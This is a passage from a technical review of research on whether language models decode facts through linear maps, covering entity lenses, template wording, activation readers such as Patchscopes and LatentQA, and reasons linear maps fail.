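For Russia, the contrastive form is meant to bring out "vodka" and "Kremlin" and suppress "Europe", which Russia shares with reference countries such as Spain and Italy. This is a drawback when the answer is something the subject shares with the references. Rohweder and colleagues showed this with 61 people whose native language, according to the model, is French. With eight non-French people as references, the contrastive lens gave "French" a median rank of 47. With eight French people, the rank fell to 665 because the subtraction removed the word. The non-contrastive lens ranked it 64th and 55th, respectively. For 23 people who weren't French speakers, the French references worked best for the contrastive lens. Because no set of references is neutral for every relation, the researchers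 prefer the non-contrastive form, although their main result uses the contrastive one.

### Predicting which maps will work

For each relation, they recorded where the lens ranked the model's own answer and took the median over subjects. They read all subjects at layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B, about halfway through the model, and used only the 28 relations, out of 47, whose subjects are named entities. The table shows some of these relations. The last column comes from a separate check, in which the model wrote freely about each subject and the researchers counted how often the correct answer appeared.

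| Relation | Median rank in the lens | Faithfulness of the affine map | Correct answer appears in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 3 | 89% | 96% |
| Country to capital | 7 | 88% | 29% |
| Athlete to sport | 17 | 95% | 69% |
| Landmark to country | 49 | 80% | 56% |
| Landmark to continent | 270 | 92% | – |
| Person to father | 5,100 | 7% | 11% |
| Person to university | 24,000 | 59% | 32% |
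| Country to currency | 31,000 | 40% | 20% |
| Company to chief executive | 32,000 | 5% | – |

Across the 28 relations, a better rank in the lens correlated with higher faithfulness (rank correlation 0.74). This is a strong result for a lens built without relation templates or answers.

Rohweder and colleagues tested three other explanations. Relations with few possible answers should be easier to decode, so they measured the average number of subjects per answer, which ranges from 1 for capitals to 189 for continents. This number correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), and controlling for it slightly raised the correlation between faithfulness and the lens, to 0.76. Some answers might also be common tokens, so they measured the probability the model gives each answer after ten generic openings. Controlling for this probability also gave 0.76, and controlling for both measures gave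 0.78. Finally, 11 of the 28 relations are about people, so one type of entity might have produced the result. Leaving out each type in turn gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

Even with the control for common answers, some of the lens's success could come from answers that are common in the training text. Faithfulness hardly correlated with the model's own probabilities (−0.11), but it correlated at 0.57 with the number of training documents that contain the answer, and the researchers didn't control for that number.

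These counts also complicate Merullo and colleagues' account. In OLMo-3-7B, the co-occurrence of subject and object correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, less than the frequency of the answer alone did. In the earlier study, co-occurrence was clearly the best predictor, at 0.82. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The earlier one measured edits instead of faithfulness, counted short sequences instead of documents in the OLMo models, and covered only factual relations.

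The correlation was positive in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, but its size varied. The table compares both forms of the entity lens with the logit lens, which needs no derivatives.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Non-contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
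| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The simpler logit lens did better than the entity lens in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, and about as well in Mistral. This weakens the case for using the entity lens, but it isn't evidence against salience, because both lenses read the subject without any relation and measure how far its representation already favours the answer.

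The researchers also tried Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, the share of top-ranked tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Its correlation with faithfulness was close to zero or negative in every model, down to −0.55 in Gemma. So a representation rich in information about the subject doesn't guarantee a good map, because the particular answer has to stand out.

The choice of prompt makes a large difference. With the prompt that worked for OLMo, the contrastive lens reached a correlation of 0.34 in Qwen3 8B. After seeing this low score, the researchers noticed that hidden states at the first position were unusually large, and they put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. The prompt "Entity: [s] is known for" gave 0.73, and "[s] is" gave 0.24. The prompts for four of the seven models in the table include the line break. The researchers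 had a good technical reason for adding it, but doing so after seeing the low score makes the result less convincing.

With only 28 relations, a few can also change the result. For presidents' years of birth and election, the map and the model had matched only in predicting a space. Without the correction for these relations, the headline correlation would have been 0.42.

### How far salience explains the result

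The lens is supposed to measure what a subject evokes, and the free-text check tests this without derivatives. For 14 relations, the model continued the prompts "[s] is best known for" and "Here are some facts about [s]. First," for 90 tokens each. The more often the correct answer appeared in these texts, the more often the lens put it in its top five, with a correlation of 0.57. The published figures also allow a more direct comparison, without the lens. Across the 14 relations, the answer's frequency in free text and the faithfulness of the relation's map have a rank correlation of about 0.70.

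Capitals are a partial exception, since only 29% appeared in the free text even though they ranked 7th under the lens and the map was faithful. A 90-token text about France can easily cover wine and the Eiffel Tower without mentioning Paris, so free text probably underestimates what the representation favours.

The lens predicts badly when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. As with the gender of names, maps did much better than predicted for universities (by 26 percentage points) and continents (by 24), where a map can be right just because there are few possible answers. Merullo and colleagues excluded continents because 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica, so a map could do well without using the subject. For fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer, maps did 26 to 38 points worse than predicted.

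The faithfulness scores are probably too high, because Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and kept the one that did best on the same subjects they used for the reported score. This inflates the scores most for relations with few subjects. The dataset has only 24 countries with their capitals, so the score of 88% means that the map matched the model on 21 of them. Those 24 include the 16 countries used for the worked examples and the derivatives.

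The evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Relations whose answers the lens ranks highly tend to have faithful maps, but those maps may not use the part of the representation that the lens reads. The researchers also applied the lens only to named entities, because a prompt like "Walk is known for" makes little sense. This excluded verbs and adjectives, whose maps were among the most faithful in GPT-J, and occupations, which matter most for research on gender stereotypes.

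### Swapping the constant between relations

A more direct experiment splits the affine map into the subject term βWs and the constant b, then combines the subject term from one relation with the constant from another. If the subject term mainly encodes what the subject evokes, the constant must specify which kind of answer to give.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject term for Australia gives "Sydney" a score of 5, "Canberra" 4 and "Paris" 0. The constant for capitals adds 3 to every capital, and the constant for largest cities adds 3 to every country's largest city.

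| Token | Subject term | With the constant for capitals | With the constant for largest cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Canberra | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The same subject term leads to "Canberra" with one constant and "Sydney" with the other. Neither constant could pick out an Australian city alone.

Rohweder and colleagues ran this test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B answers both questions correctly. They repeated it on 24 athletes, with one map for the athlete's sport and another for their position. The table shows for how many subjects the answer was correct when the researchers kept a relation's constant and changed its subject term.

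| Constant taken from | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term of the paired relation | Entity lens as subject term | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals still produced 12 capitals when combined with the subject term from the map for largest cities. Using the entity lens output of a different country produced no right answers, so the subject term carries information about the particular country.

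The swap is clearest for the countries, because the constant alone never produced a right answer. With athletes, the constant alone was right six or seven times out of 24, and an athlete's position usually reveals the sport anyway.

The entity lens was a much weaker substitute when the subjects were countries. It preserved seven of the 12 correct capitals and four of the 12 correct largest cities. A subject term from a prompt about the country's currency did about as well, preserving six and five. Much of the first swap's success therefore seems to depend on both relations having a city as the answer. This means the matrix W also carries some information about the relation, and "known for" associations supply only part of what a map needs.

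The choice of reference subjects had little effect on the swap between paired relations. Across 500 random sets of references for the constant, the map for capitals averaged 10.7 correct answers with its own subject term and 9.7 with the other relation's. The entity lens varied more, from 7 to 20 correct answers for athletes' positions. The researchers chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that used the same athletes and some of the same countries, so these results are not fully independent of that choice either.

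The map's mistakes fit the idea that frequency and salience matter. It returned the correct capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 countries that the researchers added, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes included cities strongly associated with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

The father and mother relations would make a better test, because the answers to both are people and 748 subjects appear in both. But their maps almost never produce the right name, so they can't be used for the swap.

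### A role for the relation

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proposes a model of how subject and relation might play different roles in recalling a fact. In its one-layer networks, each subject's vector is a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that the relation specifies. The researchers gave a trained network new subject vectors that encoded new facts and left the MLP unchanged. The MLP still retrieved many of these facts correctly, so it had learned to select attributes in general instead of memorising particular facts.

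When these networks had too few dimensions for all the facts, 78% to 84% of their errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. This resembles a linear map returning Geneva for the capital of Switzerland. But the facts were random and equally common, and with enough dimensions a linear map could recover nearly all of them. Salience can determine which attributes a linear map recovers only if some attributes are stronger than others, which is plausible after training on ordinary text.

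Results with invented subjects are harder to explain by the subject alone. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested four models on 15 relations, with 200 made-up subjects for each. The models can't have learned anything about an invented building such as Tedoso Hall, so they should have declined to answer, but they often placed such buildings in a real country. They made up answers more often for relations that are more linear for real subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The name "Tedoso Hall" can hardly evoke the United States in the way that "Eiffel Tower" evokes France. This suggests that a linear relation also gives the model easy access to a class of plausible answers, whatever the subject. Relations with a few dominant answers could produce the same pattern, and the study's controls make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

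### Salience and shared properties

The salience and shared-property accounts partly answer different questions. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* describes what a working map extracts, while Rohweder and colleagues predict which maps will work. Both views hold that the map reads out information already in the subject representation, and that its matrix isn't specific to one relation. The subject terms for capitals and largest cities are interchangeable, as we would expect if both maps extract the same property, roughly "cities of this country".

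Christ and colleagues swapped W together with the constant b, so some swaps may have failed only because b shifted the output towards the wrong kind of answer.

The views differ on relations such as capitals and fathers, where nearly every subject has its own answer. Neither is a coarse property like gender or continent, yet of the two, only the map for capitals is faithful. Salience explains this easily, because countries evoke their capitals but few people evoke their fathers. The property view can explain it only by treating the capital as part of a broader property, the country.

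Two experiments could test whether decodability depends on salience or on the property being coarse. The first would compare landmarks that strongly evoke their country with landmarks that don't, using only those for which the model gives the right country. A single map should work about equally well on both groups if maps just extract the property "country", but worse on the second group if salience matters. The second experiment would estimate a map only from people with very famous fathers and test it on other such people. Success would show that a map can recover salient answers even when they don't form a coarse property.

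The nearest existing evidence comes from comparing individual facts within each relation. If salience determines what a map can recover, the map should do best on the subjects for which the lens ranks the answer highly. Rohweder and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind, with correlations ranging from −0.40 to 0.66 across relations and a median of 0.24. They attribute the low values mainly to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens in the dataset. Unless better data raises these correlations, salience is a poor predictor of which subjects a map gets right, even though it predicts well which relations have faithful maps.

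## Whether the result depends on how the relation is worded

Most scores for affine maps come from a single template per relation, so a finding that an attribute is linear might hold only for that template. Rohweder and colleagues argue that a subject representation favours its answer before the prompt names any relation. If they are right, the exact wording should matter little. They take the derivatives for their entity lens from a neutral prompt.

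### What a template does

The dataset's template for athletes is "[s] plays the sport of". Lionel Messi's representation also carries information about his nationality and club, but the template selects his sport and determines what kind of word counts as an answer. The template is also part of c in o = F(s, c), the function that the affine map approximates, so a new wording gives a new function with different derivatives, and therefore a different W and b.

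Hernandez and colleagues put worked examples before the template, such as "Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis", and these also help define the task. If the examples include footballers, they show whether to write "soccer" or "football". The prompt must be worded so that the sport's name comes immediately, since only the first token of the answer counts. The test keeps only athletes whose sport GPT-J gets right, so rewording the prompt can change which athletes are tested as well as the map itself.

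Faithfulness can stay high under a bad template, because the map only has to match the model's output under that template. If some wording made GPT-J output "basketball" for everyone, only basketball players would pass the filter, and a map that ignored the subject would score 100%.

Relations with two answers are especially prone to this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that six occupations lie at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on a gender axis. The model answers "woman" for every occupation above 0 under one template, giving three women and three men, but only for those above 2.5 under another, giving one woman and five men. Both sets of answers depend linearly on the same axis, but the majority baseline rises from 50% to 83%. A poor map that usually answers "man" would score much higher under the second template.

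### Small changes of wording

Hernandez and colleagues reworded the templates of four relations and estimated new maps for each wording in GPT-J. The table gives averages over 24 sets of examples, with the standard deviation for faithfulness.

| Relation | Template | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | The capital of [s] is | 84% ± 9 | 94% |
| Capital | The capital of [s] is the city of | 87% ± 8 | 94% |
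| Capital | The capital city of [s] is | 84% ± 8 | 94% |
| Capital | What is the capital of [s]? It is the city of | 87% ± 7 | 92% |
| Sport | [s] plays the sport of | 78% ± 7 | 90% |
| Sport | [s] plays professionally in the sport of | 78% ± 9 | 90% |
| Sport | What sport does [s] play? They play | 81% ± 6 | 90% |
| Occupation | [s] works professionally as a | 41% ± 8 | 55% |
| Occupation | [s] works as a | 44% ± 11 | 58% |
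| Occupation | By profession, [s] is a | 46% ± 14 | 58% |
| Superlative | The superlative form of [s] is | 93% ± 2 | 97% |
| Superlative | What is the superlative form of [s]? It is | 92% ± 2 | 96% |

The differences between wordings are smaller than the variation between sets of examples. For capitals, eight of the 24 countries serve as examples and the other 16 are used for testing, so the gap between 84% and 87% is about half a country. Occupations vary most, but only by five points. In the paper's main results, occupations score 49%, higher than with any of the three wordings here, so other details of the set-up may matter about as much as the wording.

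This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't affect the scores for these four relations. The test is mild, though, because all the wordings ask for the same answer word and the worked examples already make the relation clear. The researchers estimated a separate map for each wording, but didn't check whether the map from "[s] works as a" still works for "By profession, [s] is a", as it should if both maps read the same attribute in the same way. Christ and colleagues' cross-evaluation, which swaps maps between relations, would be an easy way to check this.

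None of the four relations in the rewording test concerns gender. Rewording a gender relation often changes the answer words too. The dataset's gender relations use "man" and "woman", An and colleagues asked whether a person was male or female, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked whether a user's name was more likely Luna or Max. These questions could easily have different defaults, and the rewording test doesn't show how that would affect a map.

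### Prompts without the relation

Hernandez and colleagues tested prompts without relation words, such as "LeBron James basketball". The maps for sports still worked on these prompts, so the examples alone can specify a relation. This helps explain why small changes in wording made so little difference.

The maps also do about as well when GPT-J is given the subject alone, without examples or relation words. So even with a template such as "The capital of France is", the maps don't depend on anything the earlier words add to the representation of "France", and the wording affects the result through W and b.

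### A definition that includes the wording

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, define relational linearity for an exact wording. Let f(x) be the final-layer hidden state after the model has read a text x, and let q be the text that expresses the relation. The model represents q linearly if there are a matrix A and a constant vector k such that, for every text x,

f(x followed by q) = A f(x) + k

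A and k can depend on q but not on x. The equation only has to hold in the directions that affect the scores of the relevant answers, such as "yes" and "no".

If the equation holds, a linear probe can reproduce the model's answer probabilities exactly. The model gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(u_y · f(x followed by q)), where u_y is the unembedding of y. Substituting the equation gives

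exp[ (Aᵀu_y) · f(x) + u_y · k ]

This is a probe on f(x) with weights Aᵀu_y and constant u_y · k. The same reduction turns an affine map for gender into one direction and one cut-off.

Their main theorem concerns models that give identical probabilities for every text but may differ inside. In the simplest case, every final hidden state in the second model is an invertible matrix M times the one in the first, and the unembeddings change to compensate. If the first model represents q linearly, then

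f₂(x followed by q) = M [A f₁(x) + k] = (M A M⁻¹) f₂(x) + M k

so the second does too. The same argument works in reverse, so either both models have the property or neither does.

Identical outputs guarantee this simple relationship only if the two models' hidden states have the same size and the models use every dimension. Otherwise, some directions in the hidden state may have no effect on any token's score, and two models with the same outputs can differ along those directions in arbitrary, non-linear ways. Marconato and colleagues therefore require the map to read from and write to only the directions that affect the scores. With that condition, the property holds in all models with the same output distribution or in none, even if their hidden states differ in size.

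The theorem shows that whether a model is linear for a given wording depends on its outputs, not on how it happens to represent text internally. But "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is the city of" contain different texts q, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model linear for one is linear for the other. It also gives no reason to expect Llama and Gemma to agree, because their outputs differ. The theorem covers only the final layer, while most affine maps for facts start from earlier layers.

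Marconato and colleagues found that the theorem does not fully explain why linear structure is so common. It would if researchers saw only the properties that all equivalent models must share. But plots of whole vectors often show parallel differences between word pairs, and equivalent models must share this parallelism only in the directions that affect the scores. Something else about training or architecture must also favour it.

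### A probe trained on the model's answers

Valer and colleagues tested this definition in May 2026, extending it to all layers. Their probe computes w_y · f(x) + b_y for each possible answer y and applies a softmax. They trained it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's answer probabilities, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Training requires only a set of texts, a question and a list of possible answers, without correct labels.

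They also tested a weaker version of the property, in which the probe only has to match the model's most likely answer, as in the usual definition of faithfulness. In Llama-3.1, an ordinary linear classifier trained on these answers matched them nearly as often as the new probe did, but its probabilities were much further from the model's.

The texts are whole sentences rather than names. The model had to identify a sentence's language, its tense, whether it stated a fact or an opinion, and whether it was true. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the hidden states so that each was paired with another sentence's answer. A probe trained on shuffled states can learn which answers are common but nothing about individual sentences.

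The table gives F1 scores for how well each method matched the model's top answers at a middle layer. The Jacobian map is the affine map of Hernandez and colleagues.

| Relation | Sentences | Possible answers | Llama-3.1: shuffled | Llama-3.1: probe | Gemma-2: shuffled | Gemma-2: Jacobian map | Gemma-2: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9,542 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
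| Tense | 10,000 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Subjectivity | 8,090 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 9,123 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Gemma's result for tense is especially convincing because the probe matched the model's answers even though they varied a great deal between sentences, scoring only 0.05 on the index of near-constant answers. On subjectivity, where Gemma's answers hardly varied, the probe did no better than the control.

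The probe also worked for tense in Llama's final layer, with a divergence of only about 0.02. Late layers therefore don't erase tense, although Hernandez and colleagues suggested that they erase facts about a subject.

The probe did much better than the Jacobian map on tense, but it was trained on thousands of sentences and each Jacobian map on only five, so some advantage was likely. In four of the eight cases, the best boost β found was 5, the largest value tried, which suggests that the search stopped too early.

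The two methods also used different templates, because the Jacobian method needed its own prompt format. Each method therefore had to match a different set of model answers. Under the Jacobian template, Llama's answers on subjectivity leaned strongly towards "False", and Gemma's answers on language leaned towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". Part of the gap between the methods may come from this difference in wording, and running the probe on the Jacobian template would show how much.

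### Other answer words and other languages

The same study varied the wording more than Hernandez and colleagues did. It changed the answer words for truth and translated the whole instruction, including the list of 20 possible answers, for language. The hidden state came from the sentence alone, so these changes did not affect it. The table shows how well the probe matched the model's top answers at the middle layer.

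| Relation | Version | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True / False | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truth | Valid / Invalid | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truth | Yes / No | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Language | English | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Language | Italian | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Language | Spanish | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Language | Chinese | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Changing the answer words made almost no difference at this layer. It mattered substantially in Gemma's earlier layers, so a study of an early layer could have reached a different conclusion. Translation had larger effects. Averaged over layers, translation into Italian lowered Llama's score by 6.7 points, and translation into Italian and Spanish lowered Gemma's by 12.5.

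Since the hidden states were identical, the drop must come from the answers the probe had to match. Gemma may give less regular answers to an Italian instruction. Valer and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were under each translation, so it's hard to tell whether Gemma understood the Italian task less well or solved it in a less linear way.

A separate probe was trained for each version, so similar scores don't prove that the probes detect the same property. This could be checked by comparing the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" with the one that separates "True" from "False". It would also be useful to compare the direction that separates "she" from "he" with the one that separates "woman" from "man", since none of the four datasets concerns gender.

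Valer and colleagues put the instructions before the sentence, whereas Marconato and colleagues' definition puts the relation after it. Valer and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold for the original order.

### Reading a hidden state through another prompt

Patchscopes uses a template in a different way. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take a hidden state from one prompt, insert it into another and let the model finish the job. To find the largest city in the United States, they proceed as follows:

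1. Run the model on an ordinary sentence that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state at "States".
2. Run it on a second prompt, "The largest city in x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the generated text contains "New York City".

The reader needs no training and can produce any answer. It is nonlinear because the inserted vector passes through the model's own later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that these layers can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden state contained it.

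The study tested GPT-J on 12 factual and commonsense relations, none about gender, from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, and compared the results with those of a linear probe.

| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company to chief executive | 5% | 48% |
| Food to country | 5% | 64% |
| Country to currency | 18% | 51% |
| Fruit to outside colour | 36% | 71% |
| Star to constellation | 18% | 18% |
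| Athlete to sport | 54% | 46% |
| Object to its broader category | 66% | 55% |

Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six relations and significantly worse on one, the last in the table, but the comparison favours Patchscopes in two ways. The probe can only give answers from its training set, so it can almost never name the right chief executive for a new company, because nearly every company has a different one. The scoring also counted Patchscopes as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens after insertion at any layer, which gave it 28 attempts per hidden state in GPT-J, while the probe had one.

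Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, report that Patchscopes named an athlete's sport 73% of the time in Llama-3.1 when success at any insertion layer counted. With one fixed source layer and insertion only at the first layer, the figure was 16%.

### Whose knowledge the reader reports

The chief executive examples show a more basic problem. If the inserted hidden state only identifies the company as Microsoft, the later layers can supply its chief executive's name themselves. The answer would be correct even though the hidden state contributed no more than the word "Microsoft" does.

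Li and colleagues tested this by giving the reading model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. They used six relations from the same dataset. They also tested LatentQA, a method that trains a model to answer questions about inserted hidden states from every token of the text.

| Model | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

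Neither method beat the plain text on average. A reader with the same general knowledge can answer questions about these relations from the subject's name, so testing on them can't show whether the readers use or ignore what the hidden states contain beyond the text.

The researchers then invented people to control which facts each model had learned. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and left the reader unchanged. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with a name, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a target model on the new facts. The reader's answers from this target's hidden states matched the old, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

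Both methods scored zero when the attributes were made up as well as the people. This result is weaker evidence, because an unchanged reader would be unlikely to produce the name of a country it had never seen.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained the reader on the invented people. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes scored 35% when the target model had also been trained on them and 37% when it hadn't. LatentQA scored 24% and 27%. A faithful reader should have scored close to zero when the target hadn't been trained on these people. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain part of these scores, but training the target made no visible difference.

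The same error could easily occur with gender. If a reader model outputs "woman" for the hidden state at "Maria", it may have recovered the name and inferred the gender from associations learned in its own training. A direct linear readout has no such general knowledge, although a trained probe can still learn correlations from its labels.

### Attempts to separate reading from answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the original text from a single hidden state, without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. When an answer is wrong, researchers can check whether the reconstruction had already lost the information. On questions about short texts, this approach scored 61% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 49% for the best earlier reader and 3% for Patchscopes. But the questions are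 about the text's content, so they don't test whether a reader recovers knowledge that the model added.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's hidden states in English. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, one copy of the model receives a hidden state in place of a word's starting vector and writes the description, and a second network has to reconstruct the hidden state from it. Good reconstruction may not show that the description is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the two networks can develop a private code, in which a phrase might help the second network even if what it says about the hidden state is false.

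A better test uses knowledge that is in the model but not in the text. Researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then check whether a reader can name it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied readers trained on four original models to fine-tuned versions whose secret word was "moon", "ship" or "snow". The readers' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the text couldn't produce this result, although a reader might guess "moon" from hints about the night sky.

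*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Subtraction should remove much of what both models take from the text, but the secret word was still recoverable for most of the fine-tuned models. This is some of the best evidence that an activation reader can report something from the activations themselves.

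The way researchers ask still affects what they find. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the secret-word test on four models trained to describe another model's activations. Scoring each word on a list of candidates was more accurate than the other methods they tried, and the confidence scores it produced best separated right answers from wrong ones. Gender tests already have such a list, since they usually allow only two answers. But they lack a case where the target model and the model reading its activations disagree, such as when the target has been fine-tuned to treat Maria as a man's name and the reader has not.

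## Whether a failed linear map means non-linear storage

GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but an affine map almost never reproduces its answers. Hernandez and colleagues found that affine maps also fail on questions about people's parents, and Rohweder and colleagues found the same two failures in the newer OLMo-3-7B. The table shows the five relations with the lowest faithfulness in GPT-J.

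| Relation | Distinct answers | Facts GPT-J gets right | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 90 of 298 | 6% | 31% | 5% |
| Person to father | 968 | 206 of 991 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 183 of 994 | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 29 of 44 | 15% | 25% | 32% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 316 of 674 | 21% | 49% | 54% |

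Hernandez and colleagues conclude that GPT-J must use "some more complicated, non-linear decoding approach" for chief executives. They noticed that the relations a linear map fits worst have names of people or companies as answers, and they suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

### Where the answer could be

A low score is compatible with at least three situations:

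- The subject representation contains the answer in a linear form, but the method of estimating the map misses it.
- The subject representation contains the answer in a form that only a non-linear readout can recover.
- The subject representation just identifies the company, and later layers look up the chief executive once they have both the company and the question.

An affine map built from the model's Jacobian can miss an attribute that is stored linearly. Suppose the subject representation is a single number, and the model answers "trumpet" when it is above zero and "guitar" otherwise. If all trumpeters lead to one final state and all guitarists to another, a small change in the number has no effect on that state. The Jacobian is then zero at every example, so the affine map gives every musician the same answer, even though a probe that checks whether the number is positive is always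 right.

As an example of non-linear storage, suppose a representation has two numbers, each 1 or −1, and a company is American when they match. The American companies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the others are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the two groups. The product of the two numbers is 1 for American companies and −1 for the others, but a linear map can't multiply one part of its input by another.

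If later layers look up the answer, the word "storage" is misleading, because the subject representation doesn't contain the chief executive's identity. Hernandez and colleagues infer non-linear decoding, which is compatible with any of the three situations. A failed map is weak evidence for the stronger claim that the storage is non-linear.

### Few examples and poor derivatives

Both studies estimated each map from eight subjects. Going from five to eight hardly improved the scores, but a linear probe trained directly on many of the model's answers, like the one from Valer and colleagues, might still work.

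The derivatives may also be too small. Hernandez and colleagues corrected for this with the same factor, β = 2.25, for every relation in GPT-J, but they reported the size of the shortfall for only four relations, none of which is in the table. The relations that failed might only have needed a larger factor.

Rohweder and colleagues' results make this unlikely. They chose β and the layer separately for each relation, and the chief executive relation still reached only 5%. In a separate test on currencies, the map gave the right currency for one country out of ten at β = 3 and for none at β = 5 or β = 10.

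The causality scores suggest that the derivatives contain some relevant information. Edits based on the map for chief executives produced the intended name 31% of the time, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with hundreds of possible names. So some directions in the representation of a company affect which name the model gives, even though the map built from the same derivatives can't recover the name from that representation.

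### Large answer sets and shared first tokens

A map's output has to give the right token a higher score than about 50,000 others. If the only plausible answers are six instruments, an imprecise output may still be closest to "trumpet". The same imprecision could rank a chief executive's first name below dozens of similar names. Faithfulness counts only the top token, so a map that ranks the right name second scores no better than one that ranks it last.

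Large answer sets therefore make low scores more likely, whether or not the information is stored linearly. The linear map succeeds on capitals, so having a different answer for every subject isn't enough to cause failure, but the dataset has only 24 capitals.

Many answers also share a first token. Rohweder and colleagues found this problem in 61% of the distinct answers for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities. The figure exceeds 25% in six of the 47 relations.

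Shared first tokens usually make a map look better than it is. OLMo-3-7B outputs "University" as the first token for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so a map that always produced "University" would be 59% faithful. The fitted map's faithfulness was also 59%, so the score gives no evidence that the map uses the subject.

For fathers, scoring by first token could have the opposite effect, because it tests for the father's first name rather than his identity. A model might linearly represent John F. Kennedy's connection to Joseph Kennedy without making the word "Joseph" easy to read. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers, but they haven't tested whether linear maps would then succeed on the relations that currently fail.

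Some relations also have several correct answers per subject. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) studied an extended set of word pairs in GloVe's fixed word vectors and in the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The linear approximations were nearly perfect for grammatical forms and much worse for word meanings and encyclopaedic facts, especially where one word has several partners. Any map, linear or not, gives only one output for each input, so it can't match several different answers exactly.

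### Names the model takes for someone else

A linear map can also fail because the subject representation is of the wrong entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but when Rohweder and colleagues applied their entity lens, the top token was "whistlebl". They trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

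The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate its representation. This needn't reduce faithfulness if the map and the full model give the same wrong answer, since the map only has to match the model's output. But the full model can also attend to "Rolf" and "Barry" directly, so it may identify the right person even when the vector at the surname doesn't. The map receives only that vector, so it would then fail even if nothing were stored non-linearly.

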